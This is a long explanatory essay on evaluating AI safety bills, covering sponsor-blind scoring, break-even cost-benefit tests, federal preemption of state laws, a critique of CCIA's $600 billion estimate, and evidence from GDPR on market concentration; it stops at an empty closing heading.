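People give more weight to a policy's content when they have more information about it. The political scientist John Bullock gave American adults a news article about cuts or additions to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Ten of its sixteen paragraphs described the policy. He swapped the parties' positions between versions without changing the provisions. His *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* (2011) reports two experiments, with 2,473 and 3,713 people. Reversing the parties' positions moved opinion by 9 to 11 per cent of the scale, and turning an expansion of benefits into a cut moved it by 21 to 28 per cent. On the same measure, Bullock puts Cohen's effects at 25 to 43 per cent for party and 15 to 21 per cent for content.

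Bullock's figures are probably a better guide to the general public, since Cohen tested small groups of committed partisans and gave them only a paragraph or two about the plan. In an even larger experiment described by PoliSciData, 12,177 Americans read real news articles with or without the parties' positions, and including the positions mostly had modest effects. Parties also influence opinion outside experiments. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two real reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to measures their own parties had introduced.

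Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, separated the effects of information and effort, which earlier studies had mixed together. In two large experiments, giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party, but getting them to think harder did not. An organiser will therefore help assessors more by giving them a full account of a rule's duties than by urging them to concentrate. Chong and Mullinix, in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, add that information matters most when people can't tell a policy's ideological direction without the details. This is true of many AI safety rules. A duty to commission audits, for example, is neither left-wing nor right-wing.

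Detail does not entirely remove the name's influence. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* covers 24 policy issues on which Donald Trump or Joe Biden opposed the argument their supporters were reading. The leader's position moved supporters, often by more than the argument did, but the argument was as persuasive as when supporters weren't told that position. Readers seem to add the name's influence to their own judgment of the content, so even a careful reader can reach the wrong conclusion.

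Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies which company or party endorses an AI rule. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), in which people read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates and then answered questions about AI regulation, including a halt to developing powerful systems. The experiment varied who had misused AI, so it doesn't show how people react to a rule's sponsor.

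In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 American adults, two thirds thought the government had done too little about AI, with similar shares in each party, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. When asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73 per cent of Democrats but only 8 per cent of Republicans said yes. This hints that politicians' names may affect how people judge AI rules, but it does not show that a name would change opinions of a particular bill, because a question about two politicians will always divide their supporters. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave people background and arguments for and against each AI policy before asking for a view. Government Technology's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation* reports that majorities in both parties favoured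 regulation.

### How to run a blind assessment

A sponsor-blind assessment needs an editor, who may know the sponsor, and at least two assessors, who should not. The editor starts by reducing the proposal to six entries:

1. **Duties:** what someone must do or stop doing.
2. **Covered parties:** who must do it, including the thresholds and exemptions.
3. **Triggers:** the events that bring a duty into force, such as the release of a model.
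4. **Enforcer:** who checks compliance and with what powers.
5. **Penalties:** what a breach costs.
6. **Displaced law:** which existing rules would stop applying.

The editor then removes anything that identifies or praises the sponsor. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues did this with their trial summaries by deleting the journal and registration number, changing dates, replacing the authors' names with common British ones and calling each drug "experimental treatment A" or "B". For a bill, the editor would remove the title, number, list of supporters and any slogans, changing "responsible American innovators" to "developers", for example. Some statements of purpose affect how a court would read a duty, and the editor should restate those in neutral words.

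A language model could draft the stripped version of the rule. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), which included an experiment with 179 Republicans, reports that edits by language models made people more receptive to news from across the party divide. It also reports that the models overestimated how well their edits worked, so a second person should compare the stripped version with the original to check whether any exemptions were lost or any slogans remain.

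The assessors write their scoring criteria before they see any of this. Each criterion needs a description of what earns a low, middling or high score. For enforcement on a scale from 0 to 4, a rule might earn 0 if nobody can check compliance, 2 if an agency can issue fines but depends on the company's own reports, and 4 if the agency can also inspect the company. Fixing the criteria first prevents assessors from learning the sponsor's name and then deciding that the cost to startups was the main issue. The assessors score alone so that a confident colleague doesn't bias their scores.

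Scoring competing bills separately may also help. Bullock's appendix includes a 1992 study in which students judged political candidates. When students read about only one candidate, his voting record moved their approval by 23 per cent and his party moved it by 3 per cent. When they compared two candidates, the record moved it by only 1 or 2 per cent and party by 10 per cent. People may not judge bills the way they judge candidates, but scoring bills separately takes little extra effort.

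The assessors then do a sponsor swap. They imagine that a leading developer had proposed the rule, then that its main rival had, and note any score they would want to change. People who already know the sponsor can do this too. Someone who objects to an audit duty that Anthropic supports can ask whether they would still object if Meta had proposed it. If not, the objection may still be right, but they should be able to point to the clause or fact that explains why their answer changes.

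Finally, the editor reveals the sponsor's name. The assessors may change any score, but they must record both the old and new scores and the reason for the change. The reason must be a fact about the rule or the evidence for it, and general distrust of the sponsor does not count at this stage. The name can stay hidden while the assessors study the rule's effects, costs and enforcement in more depth, but they will need it to trace how the industry shaped the text.

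### An invented example

Suppose Northgate, a large AI developer, backs a bill called the Safe American Intelligence Act. Its main rival, Calder, gives its models away for others to modify. The editor produces this version:

- **Duties:** commission an outside safety audit, publish a summary, and report serious incidents within 15 days.
- **Covered parties:** developers that spent over $200 million on training models in the past year.
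- **Triggers:** each release of a new model, and each serious incident.
- **Enforcer:** a federal office that can issue fines but cannot inspect.
- **Penalties:** up to $1 million for each breach.
- **Displaced law:** all state laws on AI audits, including stricter ones.

The bill came with an estimate that audits would catch four in five dangerous faults before release. The editor marks the estimate "source withheld, not verified" and passes it on. Two assessors then score the bill on four criteria, each from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

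| Criterion | A, blind | A, name known | B, blind | B, name known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces harm | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Spares companies that pose little risk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Can be enforced | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Keeps existing protections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 16 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

During the swap, before the reveal, B imagines that Calder sponsored the rule and wonders whether "release" includes publishing a model for anyone to download. The answer would matter whoever the sponsor was. The editor checks the definition and finds that it does include this, and the scores don't change.

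When the editor names Northgate, A cuts the second score from 4 to 2 and writes, "Northgate would not back this unless it hurt smaller companies." But a company that spends less than $200 million is exempt whoever wrote the bill, and A admits that Calder's name would not have prompted the cut. A restores the 4 and, because of the suspicion, makes a note to check whether any smaller company is about to cross the threshold.

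B lowers the score for reducing harm after learning that the estimate about audits came from Northgate and that no outsider can check it. This reason concerns the evidence, so the change stands until someone produces an independent estimate. A had ignored the estimate and so has no reason to lower the score. The final totals are 9 and 8.

The low scores are more useful than the totals. Before they knew the sponsor, both assessors gave the bill 1 out of 4 for keeping existing protections, because it would override stricter state laws. Congress could fix that by overriding only weaker state laws. People arguing about Northgate's motives could easily have missed this flaw.

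### Where blinding can fail

An experienced assessor may recognise the author from the drafting. A company might define "catastrophic risk" in the words of its own published safety policy, or propose a threshold that it has argued for before. Paraphrasing hides some of these clues, but a threshold has to stay because it is part of the rule. After scoring, the editor should ask each assessor who they think the sponsor is and how sure they are. If most guess correctly, the assessment was not blind, and the organiser should rely more on the swap or find assessors from outside the field. A famous bill may be impossible to hide from anyone who follows AI policy.

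The choice and weighting of criteria can also bias the result. Suppose the organiser of the invented assessment cares most about small companies and gives the second criterion double weight. A's final scores then total 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent. Doubling the weight on existing protections instead gives 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent. If the pass mark is 60 per cent, the choice of weights decides the result, even if neither assessor knows who Northgate is. Supporters and opponents of regulation should both nominate criteria before the editor circulates the text, and the organiser should publish the result under each side's weights.

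Hiding the sponsor's name doesn't remove assessors' opinions of regulation itself. Two assessors who dislike every new federal agency will agree with each other, and their agreement will look like reliability.

### Whether blinding throws away useful information

Some doctors thought the American physicians in Kesselheim's experiment were right to discount industry-funded trials. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* argues that companies make many choices a reader can't see, such as leaving a negative study unpublished or comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* agrees that a discount could be rational if such problems are more common in industry research. It adds that a list of scandals does not show that these problems are more common there, or how large the discount should be.

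The objection has less force for the text of a rule than for a drug trial. A trial's summary leaves out much of what the researchers did, whereas anyone can read a bill's duties, exemptions and penalties in full. The objection has more force for the claims that accompany a bill, as B found with Northgate's estimate. An assessor should treat such a claim as unverified even before learning its source, and can give it less weight still after learning it.

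The sponsor's name also carries information, because a company's support for a rule may reveal some of what it knows about its models and costs. In Cohen's first experiment, students of both parties rated a plan higher when it went against what they expected of its backers, perhaps because they trusted people who seemed to be acting against their own leanings. Assessors learn the name in the last step of the procedure, after they have written down a score for the rule itself, so anyone can see how much the name changes that score.

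## Working out whether the rule would reduce harm

Both assessors of the Northgate bill first gave it 3 out of 4 for reducing harm, and one of them was relying on the sponsor's unverified estimate. Assessors can make their own estimate instead. They name the harm, trace how the duty would reduce it, and compare the outcome with what would happen under no rule, a weaker rule and a stronger rule.

### From the duty to the harm

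"AI risk" is too vague to measure. A usable description gives the harm a cause, a victim and a rough size, such as criminals using a model to black out a region at a cost of $50 billion. For Northgate's audits to prevent that, four things have to happen:

1. The developer hires an auditor who is able to find the dangerous capability.
2. The auditor finds it before release.
3. The developer fixes the model or holds it back.
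4. The criminals can't get the same help from a model the law doesn't cover.

Northgate's claim that audits catch four in five dangerous faults covers only the second step. If the claim is true and each of the other three steps succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the audits would prevent only about 27 per cent of the harm (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7).

A duty to publish safety reports protects people only if a customer, investor, journalist or official reads the reports and can put pressure on the company, or if the company takes more care because it expects such pressure.

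### Whether transparency and testing duties change conduct

There is little direct evidence on whether AI rules reduce harm. SB 53, the California disclosure law, took effect only in January 2026. It covers nearly all the large American developers, so researchers have no similar group of exempt companies to compare them with. Developers report incidents confidentially to a state office, whose first public summary isn't due until 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later.

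There is better evidence about what companies do without a legal duty. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its safety report, and xAI released Grok 4 in July and its report in August. Both companies had signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul the year before. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, developers averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The researchers made the questions harder in between, so the fall overstates the change. A law could therefore improve disclosure. SB 53 requires a report by the day of release, and anyone could check its effect on timing by comparing the delays before and after January 2026.

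Testing has led to some changes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that US government testers had found an attack that hijacked its ChatGPT Agent about half the time, and that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. The testing was voluntary. A company might respond differently if a test result meant delaying its main product for six months.

Other industries provide firmer evidence. A 2010 US law required mine owners who file with the securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these mines with others in 2017 and found that the requirement reduced safety citations by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent. Mining injuries are frequent enough to count, but nobody can measure the effect of an AI rule on a disaster that has never happened.

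Such comparisons can mislead, as they did with restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles. The county made restaurants display the grades in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that this reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 per cent. When Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the figures in 2019, they found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades appeared, and that admissions also fell afterwards in nearby counties that had made no such change. Jin and Leslie had credited the grades with a decline that would have happened anyway.

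### Choosing the baseline and the alternatives

To avoid the same mistake, assessors of an AI rule need to include four things in the baseline:

- **Existing law.** SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, so a federal duty to do the same adds little for them.
- **Liability.** Companies take some precautions because injured people can sue.
- **Voluntary practice.** When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that many of the requirements formalised what leading developers already did. If so, the law's main value will come in years when competition would otherwise tempt them to stop.
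- **Likely later laws.** State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the trade group CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). A baseline that assumes they would now stop is hard to defend.

Nobody knows which laws the states would pass later, so it is safer to judge the rule against two baselines, one where the states pass no more laws and one where they keep passing them. If the conclusion is the same under both, it doesn't depend on predicting what the states will do.

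Sponsors usually compare their bill with doing nothing. An assessor should also compare it with a weaker rule, such as incident reporting without audits, and a stronger one, such as audits plus government inspections, because a bill can be better than nothing and still be worse than both alternatives.

### A break-even test for rare disasters

An assessor who can't estimate how far a rule would reduce the risk can still work out how far it would have to. Let p0 be the yearly probability of the disaster at the baseline, p1 the probability with the rule, L the loss if it happens and C the rule's yearly cost. The rule is worth its cost if

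(p0 − p1) × L ≥ C

If five firms each pay $20 million a year, C is $100 million. For a loss of $50 billion, the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of that loss by 0.2 percentage points, because $100 million divided by $50 billion is 0.002. If the baseline probability is 1 per cent, the rule has to remove a fifth of the risk to break even. The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Fall needed, in percentage points | Share of the baseline risk |
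|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 20% |
| Cost halves to $50 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| Cost doubles to $200 million | 0.4 | 40% |
| Loss is $500 billion | 0.02 | 2% |
| Loss is $5 billion | 2 | 200% (impossible) |
| Baseline probability is 10% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Baseline probability is 0.1% | 0.2 | 200% (impossible) |

Halving or doubling the $20 million cost makes the rule easier or harder to justify, but a tenfold change in the loss or the baseline probability can decide whether it is justified at all. Naming the harm precisely narrows the range for the loss. The probability stays uncertain because there is no record of such disasters, so it usually decides the result and is more worth arguing about than the cost. If the audits remove 27 per cent of the risk, as in the four-step example, they break even at a baseline probability of about 0.73 per cent a year, or one disaster every 137 years.

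The cost does matter if it includes more than paperwork. If audits delay useful products and customers lose $400 million a year as a result, C rises to $500 million and the rule has to remove a full percentage point of risk, which is all the risk in the starting case.

Passing the test isn't enough if another rule does better. Suppose incident reporting alone costs $10 million a year and lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $50 million. The full bill costs $100 million and lowers the probability by 0.25 points, worth $125 million. Adding inspections to the bill raises the cost to $130 million and the reduction to 0.4 points, worth $200 million. The net gains are $40 million for reporting alone, $25 million for the bill and $70 million for the bill with inspections. The bill passes the test, but Congress would do better with either alternative.

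### What preemption takes away

A federal bill that replaces state laws adds its own protection but removes some of theirs. Suppose the state laws that exist or are likely to pass would lower the yearly probability of the $50 billion disaster by 0.3 percentage points, compared with having no AI law, and would cost companies $60 million. The bill from the last example could replace these laws, or it could use floor preemption, which would leave the stronger ones in place.

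| | Fall in probability, in points | Harm avoided per year | Cost per year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws only | 0.30 | $150 million | $60 million | $90 million |
| Bill replaces all state laws | 0.25 | $125 million | $100 million | $25 million |
| Bill with floor preemption | 0.50 | $250 million | $140 million | $110 million |

The bill that replaces state law looks $25 million better than having no AI laws, but it is $65 million worse than keeping the state laws that already exist, even though its duties are worth having. With floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum and lets states go further, the bill would instead be a $20 million improvement on existing law. These results depend on the invented figures, and full preemption would be the better choice in some cases. If conflicting state laws cost companies $150 million a year instead of $60 million, replacing them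 would leave the public $25 million better off than keeping them.

Such conflicts do occur. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Floor preemption doesn't solve this, because two states can both exceed the federal minimum in incompatible ways. At the same event, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts displace state rules only where they conflict directly with federal law.

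The preemption may cover much more than the new duties do. The ten-year block on state AI rules that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have stopped at least 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars, according to a Public Citizen count reported in Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). ARI (2025) found that the block also put at risk laws on children's online safety and on governments' own use of AI. An audit duty for frontier developers would replace none of these laws. Assessors can spot this mismatch by listing what a bill requires next to what it displaces.

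A time limit reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year preemption clause because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Hung (2026) argues that the 2025 debate revealed lasting pressure to centralise authority in ways that weaken the states' capacity to regulate. A state that had employed no AI specialists for ten years would need time to rebuild that capacity after the block ended.

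### How governments assess rules

US agencies follow Circular A-4, a guide to regulatory analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The version in force dates from 2003. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB reinstated it in February 2025, after President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* revoked a 2023 revision. The circular tells agencies to identify the market failure that justifies a rule, describe what would happen without the rule, and study a stricter and a more lenient option. Where agencies can't put a money value on the benefits, it recommends a break-even calculation like the one above.

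The Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* explains that an agency must submit a full analysis if it expects a rule to have benefits, costs or transfers of $100 million or more in any one year. The five-firm rule would only just meet that threshold. For rules above $1 billion, OMB also asks for a formal analysis of the probabilities. Agencies that used to be independent of the White House must now submit their draft rules for review too, under OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025). Congress doesn't have to follow the circular when it writes a bill, so this analysis might not happen until an agency turns the bill into detailed regulations, when the preemption clause is already law.

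The result depends on which version of Circular A-4 is used. Under the 2003 text, agencies discount future benefits at 3 and 7 per cent a year, so preventing a $50 billion loss thirty years away counts as $20.6 billion or $6.6 billion. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, considers 7 per cent too high but thought the 1.7 per cent in the 2023 draft was probably too low. He suggested a default of about 3 per cent. Under the 2003 text, agencies also focus on effects on American citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately, so a disaster that mainly hurt other countries would hardly affect the main figure.

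Trump's order also requires agencies to identify ten regulations to repeal for each new one, and it caps the total cost of new regulations. Because the cap doesn't account for benefits, an AI safety rule could easily pass the circular's test and still push total costs over the cap.

In its 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act, the European Commission considered a voluntary label, sector-specific rules, binding rules for high-risk uses, and binding rules for all AI. It chose binding rules for high-risk uses, with voluntary codes for the rest. It estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It described the benefits to safety and fundamental rights mostly without figures. The Commission's own review board had rejected the first draft. The assessment was out of date before the law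 passed, because legislators had added duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that the Commission had not costed.

Even a careful estimate can lead to a misleading headline. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the Commission's supporting study to claim that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years. The study's researchers replied that the think tank had taken costs meant for high-risk systems at companies with no quality controls and applied them far too widely.

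### Taking apart a $600 billion estimate

CCIA made a similar leap in November 2025, when it estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the US Treasury about $600 billion better off over the ten years to 2035. It expected $39 billion of that to come from cheaper government contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue as AI makes the economy grow.

The contract figure starts from the $1.3 trillion that the government may spend on professional services over ten years. CCIA says AI makes the workers who use it 15 per cent more productive and assumes that preemption would increase adoption by 20 per cent. It multiplies the two to get a 3 per cent saving, but offers no evidence for the 20 per cent. The calculation is also correct only if 20 more workers in every hundred start using AI. If 40 in every hundred already use it and their number grows by a fifth, to 48, the saving is 1.2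 per cent, or about $16 billion.

The larger flaw in the tax figure is that CCIA credits preemption with everything AI would add to GDP, as if state laws would otherwise reduce AI's contribution to zero. Arnon (2025) estimated in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. CCIA applies that percentage to projected GDP and counts 17.3 per cent of the gain as tax. But Arnon was comparing an economy that uses AI with one that doesn't, and his formula has no term for state regulation.

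Arnon's "very preliminary" estimate of the effect of all AI on federal deficits is $400 billion over the same decade, less than CCIA attributes to preemption alone. Extra tax revenue doesn't all go towards reducing deficits, because AI could also affect interest rates, life expectancy and defence spending, as *Can AI Restore Fiscal Sustainability in the US* points out.

The corrected tax figure is the original multiplied by the share of AI's gains that state laws would prevent. Preemption would bring in $56 billion if that share is a tenth and $5.6 billion if it is a hundredth. Nobody has established the share, but researchers could start by comparing how quickly similar businesses adopt AI in states with strict and lenient laws.

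Six months earlier, the same CCIA economist had estimated $269 billion in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). He assumed that AI would add 0.4 percentage points to growth each year, or about $120 billion, but that the gains wouldn't accumulate from year to year. Letting them accumulate, as he did in November, would have raised the tax part alone from $204 billion to about $1.1 trillion. The total is too sensitive to this one modelling choice to base a budget on.

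Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also leaves out the harm that state laws prevent. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, but the errors would be the same if a university had made them.

The argument behind the number still deserves serious attention. If state laws held back even 1 per cent of AI's gains, the country would lose about $32 billion of output over the decade, more than the audits in the earlier examples would cost. But CCIA's own examples are about consultants who can't use the same AI tool in California and Texas. Safety audits at a handful of frontier developers would cause little of that trouble. Congress could override the conflicting rules on everyday business uses and leave the states'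 safety laws alone.

### When the probabilities are guesses

Critics of cost-benefit analysis say it doesn't work under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree even roughly on how likely a disaster is. They also say it favours whatever is easy to count, such as a company's audit fees, over benefits such as preventing a disaster, which leave no record.

The US Environmental Protection Agency provided an example of the second problem in January 2026, when it said in a rule on gas turbines that it would stop putting a dollar value on the illness that cleaner air prevents. It said such figures had suggested more certainty than the evidence supported, and that it would still estimate the reductions in emissions. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) argues that critics exaggerated the legal effect, since standards under the Clean Air Act don't depend on comparing costs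 with benefits. But readers now see costs in dollars and benefits only in tonnes of emissions, and may conclude that the benefits aren't real.

The break-even test avoids part of the problem because it doesn't need an agreed probability. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of the $50 billion disaster at 0.5 per cent and another at 5 per cent. To break even, the $100 million rule has to remove 40 per cent of the risk by the first expert's estimate and 4 per cent by the second's. They can then discuss whether audits could plausibly remove that much, while still considering both costs and benefits. An agency can also explain why it should not base its decision on the numbers. The Department of Transportation's 2026 procedures allow this where the safety need is great enough, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026).

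The test can also be abused to justify a rule. Someone who sets the loss at $100 trillion can justify a rule costing $100 million by claiming that it lowers the yearly probability of that loss by one in a million. The same calculation would justify both forcing developers to publish their models so that outsiders can find faults and forbidding them to publish so that criminals can't use them. An assessor should therefore reject any claimed reduction without a plausible chain of steps from the rule to the lower risk, and should ask whether the rule might increase the risk, as a badly designed duty did in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

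Uncertainty is also a reason to prefer rules that produce information. A reporting duty costing $10 million might prevent few disasters directly, but a few years of reports on near misses would narrow the range of estimates for the baseline probability of a disaster. Congress could then better estimate what audits would prevent before deciding whether to spend $100 million on them.

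## Working out who gains and who pays

The break-even test adds up a rule's costs but doesn't show who pays them. A rule could therefore pass the test and still drive out small companies, which is the most common objection to AI safety rules. Another Townhall column repeated this objection without estimating what any proposed rule would cost. An assessor can often estimate each firm's costs from the rule's text.

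### How a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money

A firm gains from a costly rule if the rule costs its rivals enough more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled an industry with one dominant firm and many small ones that follow its price. When a rule raises the small firms' costs, they produce less. Some of their customers turn to the dominant firm, which can then charge more for the same output. It gains if this price rise is larger than the rise in its own average cost:

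ΔMC / (1 + e / (s(1 − m))) > ΔAC

The left-hand side is the price rise. ΔMC is the increase in a small firm's cost of producing one more unit, ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and m is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 per cent, customers buy e per cent less and small firms produce s per cent more.

Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, e is 1 and s is 2. A rule that adds $4 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by $2. If the rule adds only $1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit, that firm makes an extra $1 on every unit. If customers could do without the product more easily, so that e were 3, the price would rise by only $1 and the firm would gain nothing.

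The dominant firm doesn't have to drive anyone out for this to work, or lose money first as it would in a price war. Salop and Scheffman list product standards and other regulations among the possible methods. They also cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement that hurt smaller firms most because they relied more on labour.

AI safety rules mostly impose fixed costs, such as audit fees, which hardly affect the cost of serving one more customer. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the early theory of raising rivals' costs dealt with costs that vary with output. A fixed cost lets the dominant firm charge more only if it makes a rival close or keeps a new one from starting. Anyone who says that an audit requirement protects large developers should therefore be able to describe the company it would close or keep from starting.

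### What a $5 million duty costs firms of different sizes

Suppose a rule costs each developer $5 million a year, whatever its size.

| Yearly revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% of revenue | 0.01% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |

If the rule covers everyone, the critics are right. It would take a quarter of the smallest firm's revenue, 2,500 times the share it would take from the largest, and few companies could afford that. With the exemption, the smallest firm pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over the other two.

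The criticism still applies to the mid-sized firm, which pays a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. Whether that matters depends on the firm's profits. The duty takes a twentieth of its profit if it keeps 20 per cent of its revenue as profit, but half if it keeps only 2 per cent.

An assessor should also compare the cost of the duty with the other costs of competing. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A modern AI chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 69 million hours to do that many. At $2 an hour, the training run would cost roughly $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A duty that adds $5 million is unlikely to stop a company that can raise that much, but a six-month wait for permission to sell the model might.

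### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides some of the best evidence on how a costly rule affects large and small technology firms. It took effect on 25 May 2018, covers companies of every size that handle EU residents' personal data, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France. They recorded which outside vendors each site contacted for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the average site used 15 per cent fewer vendors, and sites tended to keep the biggest ones. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's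 and then dropped one, 98.9 per cent kept Google's.

The index of concentration is the sum of the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Within a week of the law taking effect, the index for all vendors rose 17 per cent, from 146 to 171, and the index for advertising rose 25 per cent, from 348 to 436. Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase, since concentration among the other vendors fell by 6.2 per cent. By the end of 2018 the overall index was back where it started, but advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated than before the law.

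The index counts how many sites use each vendor but doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether Google charged more. Johnson and colleagues also had no clean comparison group of unaffected sites, so the sudden jump is better evidence than the slow recovery. Regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020, and stricter enforcement might have made the effect last longer.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect on app developers. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, although these apps held only 3.3 per cent of the market on average. The number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent, and the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by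 40 per cent. The fall in new apps probably harmed consumers more than the exits did, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 per cent of the value they got from apps, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

The figure for exits is probably too high. A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was removing outdated apps from its store on a large scale for the first time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law.

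The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because it was about as large in Apple's store. But it began before May 2018, so it could reflect developers preparing for the law or an unrelated trend. Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison, and apps from six countries outside the EU disappeared at about the same rate as European ones. Their survey of 650 German developers does suggest the law had some effect, since one in seven said they had removed an app because of it and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

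These findings apply only partly to rules for frontier developers. Two people making an app had to meet the GDPR's main duties just as Google did, whereas a rule that starts at $500 million in revenue exempts them. An app might also cost only a few thousand dollars to make, so legal advice could easily double the cost of entering the market.

But small AI companies might still lose cautious customers even if a law exempts them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept large vendors partly to limit their own legal risk. A bank might similarly prefer an AI developer that has passed an audit to one that never needed one. This risk is probably smaller under AI safety laws, because a website can be liable for sharing data with a careless vendor, while SB 53 doesn't penalise customers for a developer's failures.

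### Which companies the thresholds cover

Three laws already set thresholds for frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act, a safety disclosure law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has a "systemic risk" tier for models that could cause large-scale harm. The figures in the last column are rough estimates, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use.

| Law | Lighter duties | Heavier duties | Companies with heavier duties in late 2026 |
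|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Also had over $500 million in revenue the year before | 5 to 10 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | 5 to 10 |
| EU AI Act | Offers a general-purpose model (as a guide, over 10²³ operations) | Model trained with over 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the European Commission | 12 to 20 |

Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI almost certainly exceed both American thresholds. Microsoft, Amazon and a few Chinese companies may too. The EU rules cover more companies because their computing threshold is a tenth as high and they have no revenue test, so they probably include smaller developers such as Mistral in France. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, many from the same few companies.

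California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a report on each model and a plan for managing risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. Developers that exceed only the computing threshold publish a simpler report. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes similar tiers in New York. New York also makes large developers pay fees towards the cost of administering the law, according to BillTrack50.

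The RAISE Act originally defined large developers as those spending at least $100 million on computing power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators then replaced this with California's revenue test. A start-up that has raised $1 billion, spends $300 million on computing and has no sales would have had the heavier duties under the original text but escapes them under the amended one. The change helps challengers but could weaken the law, since a developer's lack of sales doesn't make its model safer.

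### Cases the threshold doesn't settle

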